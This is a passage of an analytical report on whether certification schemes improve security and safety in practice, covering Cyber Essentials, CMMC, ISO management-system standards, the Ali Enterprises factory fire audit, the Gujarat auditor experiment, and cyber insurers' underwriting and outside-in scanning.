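For the basic certificate, an organisation answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it off and an assessor reviews the answers without testing the organisation's computers. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same controls but adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems, which gives buyers more confidence. Both certificates last a year. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, believed from its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements. When it moved up to Plus, the outside assessment found faults, which the company then fixed.

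The list is short because it came from an investigation of attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, describes the investigation in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. The NCSC's forerunner, which carried it out, judged that the attackers were capable but had not used cutting-edge techniques. At least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The agency then worked with industry to build a certificate around the controls, and the basic set has not changed since.

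The NCSC also states which threats the scheme addresses, comparing them to a thief trying a front door to see if it is unlocked. It tells organisations that face advanced, targeted attacks to do more. A manager who reads the scheme's terms therefore has less excuse than Heartland's managers had for treating a pass as proof of security, although a customer who sees only the certificate may still make that mistake.

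Researchers at Lancaster University tested whether the five controls suit that threat. According to DSIT, Such and colleagues (2015) analysed 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit from the internet, and found that the controls mitigated 99% of them. None were mitigated without the controls. In 2019 they found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these, partly mitigated 29% and failed to mitigate 1.5%. This is good evidence that the minimum is not too low for common attacks when a firm applies the controls properly, but it does not show how many certified firms do so.

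### The 92% claim

Clark, then cyber security minister, said in her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. Her evidence was that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. NCSC (2024) repeated the figure in its annual review.

Anne W traces the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. UK organisations that have a turnover under £20 million and have certified the whole organisation can opt in to this policy, which covers up to £25,000. *Insurance Cover*, a page by CyberSmart, which sells certification, directs claims to the insurer AIG, but that does not establish that AIG produced the figure.

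A year earlier the NCSC's figure was 80%. DSIT reports that this figure came from claims made in 2022 and compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. A move from 80% to 92% means that certified organisations went from making 20 claims for every 100 in the comparison group to 8. The same five controls seem unlikely to have become so much more effective so quickly. A small number of claims or a change in the comparison group could more easily explain the move, but neither Clark nor Anne W gives the number of policies, the number of claims or the period.

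It is also unclear who the uncertified policyholders are, since the free policy comes with the certificate. If they are the insurer's other customers, they chose to buy cover, perhaps because they expected to need it, whereas certified firms got theirs at no extra cost. Some certified firms already had a larger policy elsewhere, according to DSIT's interviews, and might claim on that instead.

An example shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 certified firms and 10,000 uncertified ones, and certification has no effect on security. Careful firms have a 1% chance of an incident each year, and careless firms have a 6% chance. Careful firms seek certification more often, so they make up 90% of the certified group but only 25% of the uncertified group. Certified firms claim on this policy for a fifth of their incidents, because many have other cover, while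 uncertified firms claim for four-fifths.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful firms | 9,000 | 2,500 |
| Careless firms | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| Incidents in a year | 150 | 475 |
| Claims on this policy | 30 | 380 |

Selection alone makes incidents 68% rarer among certified firms, and the difference in claiming widens the gap in claims to 92%. With these risks, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 83%, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. It could produce a 92% gap only if careless firms were at least 12.5 times as risky as careful ones.

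Some evidence suggests selection is weaker than in the example. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certified organisations gave a contract requirement as their main reason for first getting the certificate, and another 17% gave a customer's requirement. Only 16% said they mainly wanted better security. Many firms therefore sought certification because others required it, rather than because they were unusually careful. But firms that win government contracts may be better run than those that don't, and an applicant too disorganised to fix its faults never gets a certificate.

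### What certified organisations told the evaluators

The evaluation draws on 606 survey responses from organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, 33 follow-up interviews, and a comparison survey of 516 organisations that had never held it. Neither survey is a random sample in practice. The scheme's own certification bodies passed on most of the invitations to certified organisations, so the response rate is unknown. Researchers telephoned 8,845 organisations to recruit most of the comparison group, and 6% took part.

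Of the certified organisations, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because uncertified organisations felt almost as safe. 97% of certified organisations and 92% of uncertified ones were confident that they were protected against a common, unsophisticated attack. DSIT says the uncertified organisations were probably overconfident. That may be right, but the certified organisations could be overconfident too.

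The interviews give better evidence that weak organisations improved. About half of the certified organisations interviewed said the process had exposed weaknesses. One large company discovered 500 to 600 machines reaching the end of their supported life. Without the scheme, its representative said, "There wouldn't have been anyone keeping an eye on it". A mechanical engineer who looked after security at a very small firm thought he was doing well until an IT specialist, brought in for the certificate, found gaps.

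Taken literally, however, the survey answers suggest that the scheme changed very little. DSIT asked how fully organisations would have put each control in place if they had never sought certification, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. But people probably overestimate what they would have done unprompted, and the two examples above show that someone can be confident about a control that isn't working.

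### Whether they stop at five

Of the certified organisations, 76% said they had taken steps beyond the five controls, most commonly by adopting ISO 27001. This figure bears most directly on ceilings, and it suggests that most organisations do not treat the certificate as sufficient. However, DSIT did not ask uncertified organisations the same question, and some of the extra steps may have come before certification.

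Another survey it cites does have a comparison group. In the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey of 2023, 66% of businesses that used Cyber Essentials had a formal incident response plan, against 18% of other businesses. Their boards were also more likely to have held security training or an awareness session (59% against 15%). The five controls include neither practice, so if the scheme had drawn effort away from unchecked tasks, the gaps would probably be smaller or reversed. Selection could again account for much of the difference.

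One very small organisation told interviewers that it installs updates within two days, although the scheme allows 14. Two others called the self-assessment a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. They may never have meant to do more, in which case the certificate did not hold them back. The survey does not appear to have included a question on whether anyone had dropped a safeguard because the scheme did not require it. Its results also combine the answers of 74 organisations whose certificates had lapsed with those of 532 current holders. Separating them might have hinted at whether practice declines once the yearly check ends.

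Buyers' behaviour matters too, because in the pass/fail model described earlier, a ceiling appears when a certificate replaces better information. Certified organisations that vet their suppliers' security spend an average of 264 minutes on each check. They estimate that a check takes 58 minutes less if the supplier has the basic certificate and 84 minutes less if it has Plus. By these rough estimates, buyers still do at least two-thirds of their usual checking. One large company complained that no customer's questionnaire had ever let it skip the remaining questions because it was certified. The continued checking annoys suppliers, but it preserves their reason to do more than the minimum.

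The evidence that certified suppliers cause fewer incidents is thin. Clark said that organisations which require third parties to hold the certificate have fewer third-party incidents, but gave no figures. In the evaluation, 8% of certified organisations had noticed a fall in incidents since using the scheme to manage supply-chain risk, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say.

### Few of the weakest organisations take part

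Cyber Essentials can only lift organisations that join it, and few have. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes the scheme as the minimum NCSC would recommend to every organisation, and reports 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates issued between April 2024 and March 2025, a rise of 19%. *Does Cyber Essentials Reduce Your Cyber Insurance Premium?*, an anonymous web page, gives 42,288 and 13,707 for 2025. If that is right, growth has continued, but fewer than 1% of the UK's roughly 5.6 million organisations hold a current certificate. The same page says 3% of businesses are certified, which would be consistent with these figures only if it excludes most of the smallest businesses.

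Take-up of Cyber Essentials is lowest among the organisations that seem to need it most. The table shows the share of private businesses that held a certificate in 2022–23 and, from DSIT's comparison survey, the share of never-certified organisations that used no other security standard.

| Number of staff | Businesses with Cyber Essentials | Never-certified organisations using no other standard |
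|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 10 to 49 | 3.8% | 77% |
| 50 to 249 | 12.6% | 74% |
| 250 or more | 30.8% | 43% |

If certified organisations had incidents as often as other organisations, preventing all their incidents would reduce the national total by less than 1%. The benefit would be larger if measured in money or employees, because large organisations are much more likely to be certified.

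Some organisations without the certificate also use the controls. In the comparison survey, 13% had used the scheme's published guidance to improve their security, and 12% believed they met all five controls. Even organisations with more demanding certificates may lack some of the basics. Of 53 that held ISO 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the controls.

### American defence contractors

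The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires much more of the department's suppliers. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), Level 1 requires 15 basic controls. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings, need at least Level 2, which has 110 requirements. Level 3 adds another 24.

As with the two British certificates, much of the argument is about who assesses compliance. Greenberg Traurig (2025), another law firm, reports that the department expected 35% of its contractors to need a third-party assessment at Level 2, and only 2% to be able to self-assess at that level. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Third-party assessments were due to become a condition of relevant contracts a year later, in Phase 2 of the rollout.

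On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that some small and mid-sized suppliers had told Reuters that compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars and that they were reconsidering defence work. A costly minimum may drive weak suppliers out instead of improving them, as with the laggard in Ronnen's model and the childcare centres in poorer areas, which would leave the department with fewer firms to buy from.

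National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) explains that contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, but that new contracts may not demand an outside assessment during the pause. The department set up a task force to review the programme. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the task force had more than 1,100 responses from industry by early September, and that over half supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that the programme should rely less on assessments at a single point in time, which might help with lapses between audits. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October.

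The pause gives some indication of what contractors do when an expected audit goes away. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a summer survey by Redspin, an assessment firm. About 22% of respondents had delayed certification or slowed their work towards it, and 20% had paused spending on it. But for each type of broader security spending, 75% to 84% reported no change. So most contractors seem to have had reasons beyond the audit for maintaining their security.

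Redspin sells these assessments, and it ran the survey within weeks of the announcement. Many contractors still had a reason to continue, since only 11% of subcontractors said the larger firms they supply had paused their own CMMC requirements. The 110 requirements also stayed in force, so the survey cannot show what would happen if the minimum itself disappeared.

The government is still carrying out selected assessments of its own during the pause, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). Comparing these with the same contractors' self-assessments would show how far the department can rely on self-assessments, much as the independent rechecks did in Gujarat. The department would have to choose the contractors at random, because choosing those it already suspected would make self-assessments look less reliable than they are.

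### What a convincing test would need

A before-and-after study of certified firms would not be enough to show that certification improves security, because small British firms are improving anyway. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that the share of small businesses carrying out risk assessments rose from 41% to 48% in a year, and the share with a formal policy on security risks rose from 51% to 59%. Few of these businesses were certified, so certification cannot have caused much of the increase.

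A better test would take a large group of firms that had never been certified and offer a random half of them free help with certification. The NCSC's existing network of approved advisers for small organisations could provide the help. Researchers would compare all the firms that got the offer, including those that turned it down, with all the firms that didn't, because comparing only those that accepted would reintroduce selection bias.

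Incidents are too rare to be the trial's only measure. Suppose certification halves a firm's yearly risk from 4% to 2%. If every firm accepted the offer of certification, the trial would need about 1,140 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only a quarter accepted, the gap between the groups would shrink to half a percentage point, and each group would need about 22,600 firms. Researchers could use fewer firms if they also tested security directly, for example by checking for missing updates on a date the firms did not know in advance.

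To test for a ceiling, the trial would have to include firms that already did more than the five controls require. Researchers should measure these firms twice before making the offer, using the first measurement to identify the leaders and the second as their baseline. That would avoid the regression to the mean that made the nursing-home results hard to interpret. They should also track work the certificate doesn't cover, such as backups and incident planning. If leaders with the offer ended up doing less of that work, or installing updates more slowly, than leaders without it, Cyber Essentials would be holding them back.

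## Management-system certificates for quality, environment and worker safety

Factories used management-system certificates long before software companies adopted ISO 27001, and researchers can compare certification with physical results such as injuries and pollution. The main standards are ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO 45001 for worker safety. ISO 45001 replaced OHSAS 18001, the subject of most of the injury research.

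### Plan, do, check, act

All of these standards require an organisation to repeat the plan-do-check-act cycle. Suppose a metal workshop wants an ISO 45001 certificate. In the planning step, managers and workers list the hazards, notice that one press has no guard, and set a target of no hand injuries that year. They then fit a guard and train the operators. To check the result, they record injuries and near misses and carry out an internal audit, from which they learn that operators take the guard off because it slows them down. The workshop acts on this by buying a guard that doesn't get in the way, and the cycle starts again. An outside auditor looks at the records, talks to staff and walks the floor to see whether the workshop follows the cycle in practice.

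The certificate shows that a company is running the management cycle, but not how many people get hurt or how much the company pollutes and wastes. Suppose one dye house uses 50 litres of water per kilogram of cloth and aims to cut that by 2%, while another uses 120 litres and aims to cut that by 5%. If both meet their targets, the first will use 49 litres and the second 114. Both can hold ISO 14001, even though the second uses more than twice as much water, because the standard sets no limit on water use.

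A manager who wants to avoid awkward questions from auditors may set easy targets, just as a software company can promise less in its SOC 2 controls. But a workshop that records every near miss will probably find hazards it would otherwise have overlooked. Only data on results can show which tendency is stronger.

### Who gets certified and what changes afterwards

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied what happened to Californian companies and their workers after the companies adopted ISO 9001. Only about 0.6% of companies adopted it in a given year. Levine and Toffel used each company's earlier characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard, then compared adopters with similar companies that had not. The matched sample had nearly 1,000 companies.

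Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than those in the comparison group. Adopters that survived also grew faster in sales, employment and average pay than survivors in the comparison group. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is a standard for quality rather than safety, so even a small fall in injuries would be a side benefit.

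The survival result is probably the least reliable evidence that the standard itself helps. An owner who expects to close next year has no reason to pay for a certificate, and matching on past records cannot fully account for what owners expect. As with ISO 27001, the growth may come from a contract that required the certificate.

Whether certified workplaces are safer is a separate question from whether certification makes them safer. Suppose uncertified workplaces have 4.0 injuries a year per 100 workers. Workplaces that later get certified have 3.2 beforehand and 2.8 afterwards, while the rate at the others stays at 4.0. Certified workplaces then have 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers, but 0.8 of that difference existed before certification, so certification accounts for at most 0.4. The full 1.2 matters to a buyer choosing a safe supplier, but a government deciding whether to make certification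 compulsory should consider the 0.4, and might get less than that from companies that never wanted a certificate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found two separate effects for OHSAS 18001. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified, and injuries fell further after certification. *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, an earlier version of the paper, describes how they combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

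The injury data come from employers' own records, which can mislead in either direction. A safety manager who wants to keep the certificate may record fewer injuries, while a workplace that has just improved its record-keeping may record more.

Listed companies show a similar improvement. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, followed 211 American manufacturers with the certificate and found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved more than expected. The gains were larger at companies with complex operations and at those where a fault in one step quickly disrupts the next. Formal procedures plausibly help most there because no single supervisor can see every hazard. But companies choose when to get certified, and may do so in the same year that they hire new managers or replace old machines, which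 could also explain some of the gains.

Smaller samples give less encouraging results. Of three certified companies in Iran, only one improved its safety record after certification. When three other companies were included, injuries were not clearly lower in years when a company was certified. Six companies are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the results show that certification does not guarantee a better safety record.

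### Certified plants that barely use their systems

Decoupling, or holding a certificate without putting the standard into practice, could explain why results vary so much. Research on individual ISO 14001 facilities supports this explanation. Overall, certified facilities did not perform significantly better on environmental measures than uncertified ones. Those that fully implemented the standard did better than uncertified facilities, while those that implemented it poorly did about the same.

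A mixture like this can hide a real benefit. Suppose 30 of every 100 certified plants use the system properly and cut pollution by 20%, while the other 70 file the paperwork and change nothing. The average cut across all 100 is 6%. If the standard deviation of pollution between plants is 30%, a study would need about 390 certified and 390 uncertified plants for an 80% chance of detecting that average. If researchers could pick out the plants that use the system properly, about 36 in each group would be enough. Two unbiased studies of a few dozen plants could therefore reach opposite conclusions about ISO 14001.

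The difference in pollution between good and poor implementers does not prove that good implementation reduced it. A plant with capable engineers will probably both use the standard well and pollute less. It may also have had a good system before it was audited. To find out what the certificate itself adds, researchers need to compare certified plants with plants that have a complete system but no certificate. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements*, set up this comparison and included a third group of plants with incomplete systems. They point out that governments around the world were encouraging plants to adopt these systems with little evidence about which kinds were associated with greater improvements.

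Nor do the poor implementers show a compliance ceiling, since they performed about as well as uncertified plants.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire destroyed the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Police investigators estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. An early inquiry counted 259 deaths, and later reports gave a figure of 262. The exact number is uncertain because many bodies were burnt beyond recognition and most workers had no formal contract.

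Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard created in 1997 by Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York non-profit. SA8000 requires a certified factory to provide a safe workplace and take effective steps to prevent accidents, as well as have a working management system. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors found that Ali Enterprises met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. It adds that SAI got much of its funding from corporations and relied on 21 affiliates for its monitoring.

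A federal report on the fire described a very different building. It had no fire alarms, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

SAI set the standard, and a related organisation accredited the certifiers, including the Italian company RINA. RINA issued the certificate but never visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour-rights groups. RINA had subcontracted the June and July audits to a local company, RI&CA, which was not accredited itself and had an unusually high approval rate in Pakistan.

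RINA maintains that the audit was sound. It said in a statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website that the factory met SA8000 at the time of the audit but apparently no longer did when the fire broke out two months later. The card industry gives much the same explanation when a certified company is breached. RINA's explanation could account for the locked exits, since a manager can lock a door the day after the auditors leave. It is less convincing for the missing alarms, the window grids and the mezzanine, unless someone removed the alarms and did the building work within those two months.

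RINA also wrote in 2013 that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. They may well have, but photographs don't show whether an exit is locked on an ordinary working day. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs, so interviews might not have revealed locked exits either. The audit reports could help settle the matter, but RINA refused to show them to campaigners, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clean Clothes Campaign writes open letter to RINA*.

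Other auditors had already passed the factory. KiK, the German discount retailer that was its main customer, said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the building four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings were left. Either two sets of auditors missed serious faults, or the factory fixed them and then let them return. Better or unannounced audits could catch both kinds of failure, and neither shows that SA8000 made the factory less safe than it had been.

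The certificate may still have made a buyer less watchful. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith, and mentioned both the new SA8000 certificate and its own audits. A buyer with neither might have sent someone to check that the doors opened.

Investigators later concluded that the fire was a planned attack, according to an article linked from Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*. That conclusion matters for who was guilty of starting the fire but has little bearing on the audit, because workers need alarms and open exits whatever the cause of a fire.

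### What followed for the certifier

Five days after the fire, SAI announced that RINA had voluntarily suspended its SA8000 audits in Pakistan. In December it banned subcontracting there and said it might extend the ban to other high-risk countries. RINA blamed the government for failing to follow up inspections.

In September 2018, survivors' representatives, unions and campaign groups complained to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office arranged mediation, which according to the OECD led to a settlement that the complainants signed but RINA did not. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says the proposed terms included a $400,000 payment to those affected.

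Italy National Contact Point (2020) recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability, and that it check more carefully for risks when working in places like Pakistan's textile industry. RINA refused to let the Contact Point publish the mediator's report. RINA later said it would arrange scholarships for schoolchildren in Pakistan, but that it rejected any liability and did not consider an apology appropriate.

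KiK, by contrast, contributed $5.9 million to the victims and their families after a four-year campaign. The buyer therefore bore most of the cost of a failure the certifier was supposed to prevent. A certifier that expects to pay little after a disaster has less reason to spend money checking whether the doors open.

Critics treat the fire as typical. Finnegan (2013) includes it as a case study in *Responsibility Outsourced*, a report for the American union federation AFL-CIO that gives a history of, in the words of its subtitle, 20 years of failure. Disasters show how badly an audit can fail, but a list of them cannot be used to estimate the failure rate, because factories that became safer after an audit do not make the news.

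Larger datasets do suggest a general problem with who pays for audits. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors might be more lenient when the supplier pays, but suppliers who pay might also run better factories, or buyers might pay for audits where they already suspect trouble. Separating these explanations requires varying the auditor's terms at random.

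### Changing who the auditor answers to

In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 plants to have a pollution auditor assigned to them. A central pool paid these auditors, and an independent agency sometimes rechecked their work. The auditors measured pollution against legal limits, whereas ISO 14001 certifiers judge a management system. But companies choose and pay their ISO 14001 certifiers, as Gujarat's plants ordinarily chose and paid their auditors.

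Under the ordinary system, auditors wrongly reported 29% of pollution readings as within the limit. The new terms reduced that to about 5%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new terms, so the difference was not just due to better auditors signing up for the better-paid work. The leniency came mainly from the terms, not from a few dishonest firms.

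Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have had a separate effect. In the first year, every auditor under the new terms received 45,000 rupees per audit. In the second, the least accurate quarter received 35,000, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. When this scheme began, the pollution these auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the ordinary system barely changed. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, and something else could have changed at the start of that year.

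Misreporting continued under the new terms. Auditors still reported particulate levels just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) at 39% of plants, while rechecks showed levels in that range at only 14%.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. The table shows the effect of the new terms, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

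| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pollution, standard deviations | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Water pollution, standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.61 to 0.01 |
| Air pollution, standard deviations | −0.05 | −0.16 to 0.06 |
| Readings within the legal limit, percentage points | +2.7 | −2.6 to +8.0 |

Pollution fell, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed because many of the worst plants polluted less but still exceeded the limit. Almost all of the fall came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of the distribution, and pollution at the very top dropped by more than half a standard deviation.

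The way the regulator enforced the limit explains why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when they found one at more than ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for a heavily polluting plant than for one slightly over the limit. This suggests that truthful auditing improves practice only where someone acts on the result.

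The average also depends on a few extreme plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

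The rechecks also found more very low particulate readings than the ordinary auditors had reported, so the auditors had apparently recorded some very clean plants as barely legal. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write in a figure just under the limit than to take a proper sample and document an unusually low reading. If so, clean plants got no credit for their low emissions and, as in the pass/fail model, would have had little reason to stay far below the limit, apart from pride or the savings from wasting less.

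The estimated effect of more accurate audits on pollution was close to zero up to about the 75th percentile, so the cleaner part of the distribution did not get dirtier. However, the estimates at individual points are imprecise, and the analysis compares whole distributions rather than following the same clean plants over time.

The experiment would be harder to repeat for ISO 45001. An agency can measure the smoke from the same boiler ten days later and compare the numbers, but two auditors can honestly disagree about whether managers review hazards well enough. Certifiers could still recheck simple facts, such as whether an exit opens or an alarm sounds, and those facts mattered most at Ali Enterprises.

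### Do the best workplaces fall back?

The injury research offers some evidence that certification does not generally act as a ceiling on safety. In Viswanathan and colleagues' data, workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification already tended to be safer than others, and their injuries fell afterwards. Injuries should have risen if certification usually led good workplaces to relax, and chance alone would also have pushed an unusually low injury rate back up.

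That result is an average, so some of the best performers could have got worse. For example, a chemical plant with an exceptional safety record might move its best engineer from inspecting valves to preparing documents for the auditor, while ten ordinary plants improve. Lo and colleagues' findings on manufacturers and the small fall in injuries that Levine and Toffel found are also averages. Only a study that tracked the safest workplaces separately would detect such a decline.

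ISO 45001 also gives a leading company less to fall back to, because it sets no injury rate that counts as good enough. A refrigerator maker, by contrast, knows exactly how efficient a model must be to earn its label. A company could still settle into easy targets, as the second dye house might if it aimed for a 1% cut every year. Comparing the targets companies set before and after certification would test this more directly than counting certificates. Companies already have these records because the standards require written objectives.

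## Cyber insurers: from questionnaires to outside scans

A cyber insurer loses money when its customers suffer attacks, whatever certificates they hold. Suppose it sells policies to 1,000 firms at $10,000 each, and the average claim costs $400,000. If 2% of the firms claim in a year, it pays out $8 million of its $10 million in premiums, and if 3% claim, it pays out $12 million. The accountant who signs a firm's SOC 2 report earns the same fee whether or not a breach follows. A certificate should matter to an insurer only if certified firms claim less. The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials is evidence that they do, but not proof.

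Insurers can use good predictions to charge risky firms more without making any of them safer. For example, *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that firms with more negative online sentiment appeared more likely to have cyber incidents. An insurer could raise those firms' premiums, but improving their online reviews would not make them harder to hack.

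### Underwriting by questionnaire

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant and at what price. Early cyber insurers had few past losses to base these decisions on. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* gives the cost of two security assessments around 2000 as $20,000 and $25,000, a lot for a small firm to pay before it has bought any cover. A questionnaire is much cheaper. The applicant answers questions about its controls and an executive signs the form, so the organisation itself attests to the answers.

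Ransomware, in which attackers lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, made insurers more selective from 2019. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan describes 12 kinds of control that insurers made minimum requirements for cover, including tested backups and staff training. A business that fell short on any of them was more likely to be refused. Insurers often relied on applicants to say whether their own controls met the requirements.

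### Two disputes over multi-factor authentication

One of the 12 controls is multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone. In March 2022 the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed an attestation about the company's use of it. The insurer Travelers issued ICS a policy that took effect on 4 April. ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May, apparently its second in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

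Travelers then found that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall, not its server, according to Browne Jacobson, another law firm. In July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the $1 million policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. Travelers claimed it would not have issued the policy had it known, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). On 26 August the two sides agreed to have the policy declared "null and void, from its inception" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Because they settled, no judge had to decide whether ICS had misrepresented its security.

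Losing cover is a heavier penalty than merchants face for a false answer on a PCI DSS questionnaire, but it may still be too small to keep a firm honest. For example, a firm might save $40,000 a year by not extending multi-factor authentication to all its systems. If it has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would use up its $1 million policy, and the insurer investigates every claim, then falsely answering "yes" costs it an average of $20,000 a year in lost cover, half of what it saves. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) deals with this kind of arrangement, in which the insurer checks a customer's security after an incident. The threat of a check also doesn't deter a manager who wrongly believes the answer is true.

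The City of Hamilton, in Ontario, lost its claim because its policy excluded any loss whose root cause was the absence of multi-factor authentication. The insurer had asked for multi-factor authentication in late 2022, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025), and one councillor said that the city knew in 2023 that it did not comply. Staff began introducing it only in January 2024. The next month, a ransomware attack disabled about 80% of the city's network. A legal review concluded that the insurer was entitled to refuse the claim.

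CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack* puts the denied claim at C$5 million. Headlines reported the refusal alongside the C$18.3 million that the attack had cost by mid-2025, but the city would have had to pay more than C$13 million of that even if the insurer had paid in full.

A security audit had warned the city in 2021, before the insurer imposed its condition. The city's auditor general found that staff had left most of the audit's recommendations undone at the time of the attack because they lacked resources, steady leadership and institutional support, according to the Hamilton Independent. The audit and the exclusion clause both failed to get Hamilton to act in time. The city improved its controls and renewed its insurance after the attack. Neither case shows a ceiling, because both organisations were below the insurer's minimum.

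### What an insurer can see from outside

Insurers no longer have to rely only on what applicants tell them. They can also use outside-in evidence, which is any sign of an organisation's security that anyone can observe from the internet without its cooperation. Some signs come from scans like those that PCI DSS requires, and others from publicly visible settings and lists of computers that have sent spam or attacked other computers.

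| Weakness | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|
| Remote-access service open to the internet | Usually, because it answers connection attempts |
| Unpatched software on a public server | Often, from the version it reports or how it responds |
| Mail settings that let others forge the company's address | Yes, because the settings are public |
| Staff passwords leaked from another website | Sometimes, but not whether they still work |
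| No multi-factor authentication on an internal server | No |
| Backups that nobody has tried to restore | No |
| Security alerts that nobody reads | No |

Before selling a policy, an insurer can use a scan to check an applicant's answers, set the price or require a fix. During the policy it can scan again and warn the customer when a new weakness appears, which a yearly questionnaire cannot do. Bitsight, which sells security ratings calculated from this kind of data, says in *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* that seven of the ten largest cyber insurers use its ratings.

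A scan would not necessarily have caught the problem at either ICS or Hamilton. At ICS, the firewall, which faces the internet, was the only part with multi-factor authentication. Hamilton's attackers got in through an exposed system with weak credentials, according to ISACA, an association of IT auditors. A scan could probably have found that system, but it is less clear whether it could have found the missing control. CP24 (2025) reported that the gap was in the city's online services, while the mayor described it as deeper inside the organisation.

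### Forecasting breaches

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested whether data gathered from outside an organisation can predict a breach. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Five were signs of poor management, such as website certificates that browsers do not trust and mail servers that forward anyone's messages. Most of the rest tracked how many of the organisation's computers appeared on lists of sources of spam, phishing and scanning. Their data ran from August 2013 to December 2014, and they trained a model on the earlier incidents and tested it on later ones.

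At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and 10% of the others. At another, it flagged 88% and 4%. In the largest of the three sets of incidents, the model forecast incidents up to a year ahead about as well as one month ahead, which matters because insurance policies commonly last a year.

Even with those rates, a flagged firm may be unlikely to have a breach. Suppose an insurer scans 10,000 firms, 100 of which will have a breach within the year.

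| True and false positive rates | Breached firms flagged | Other firms flagged | Share of flagged firms breached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% and 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
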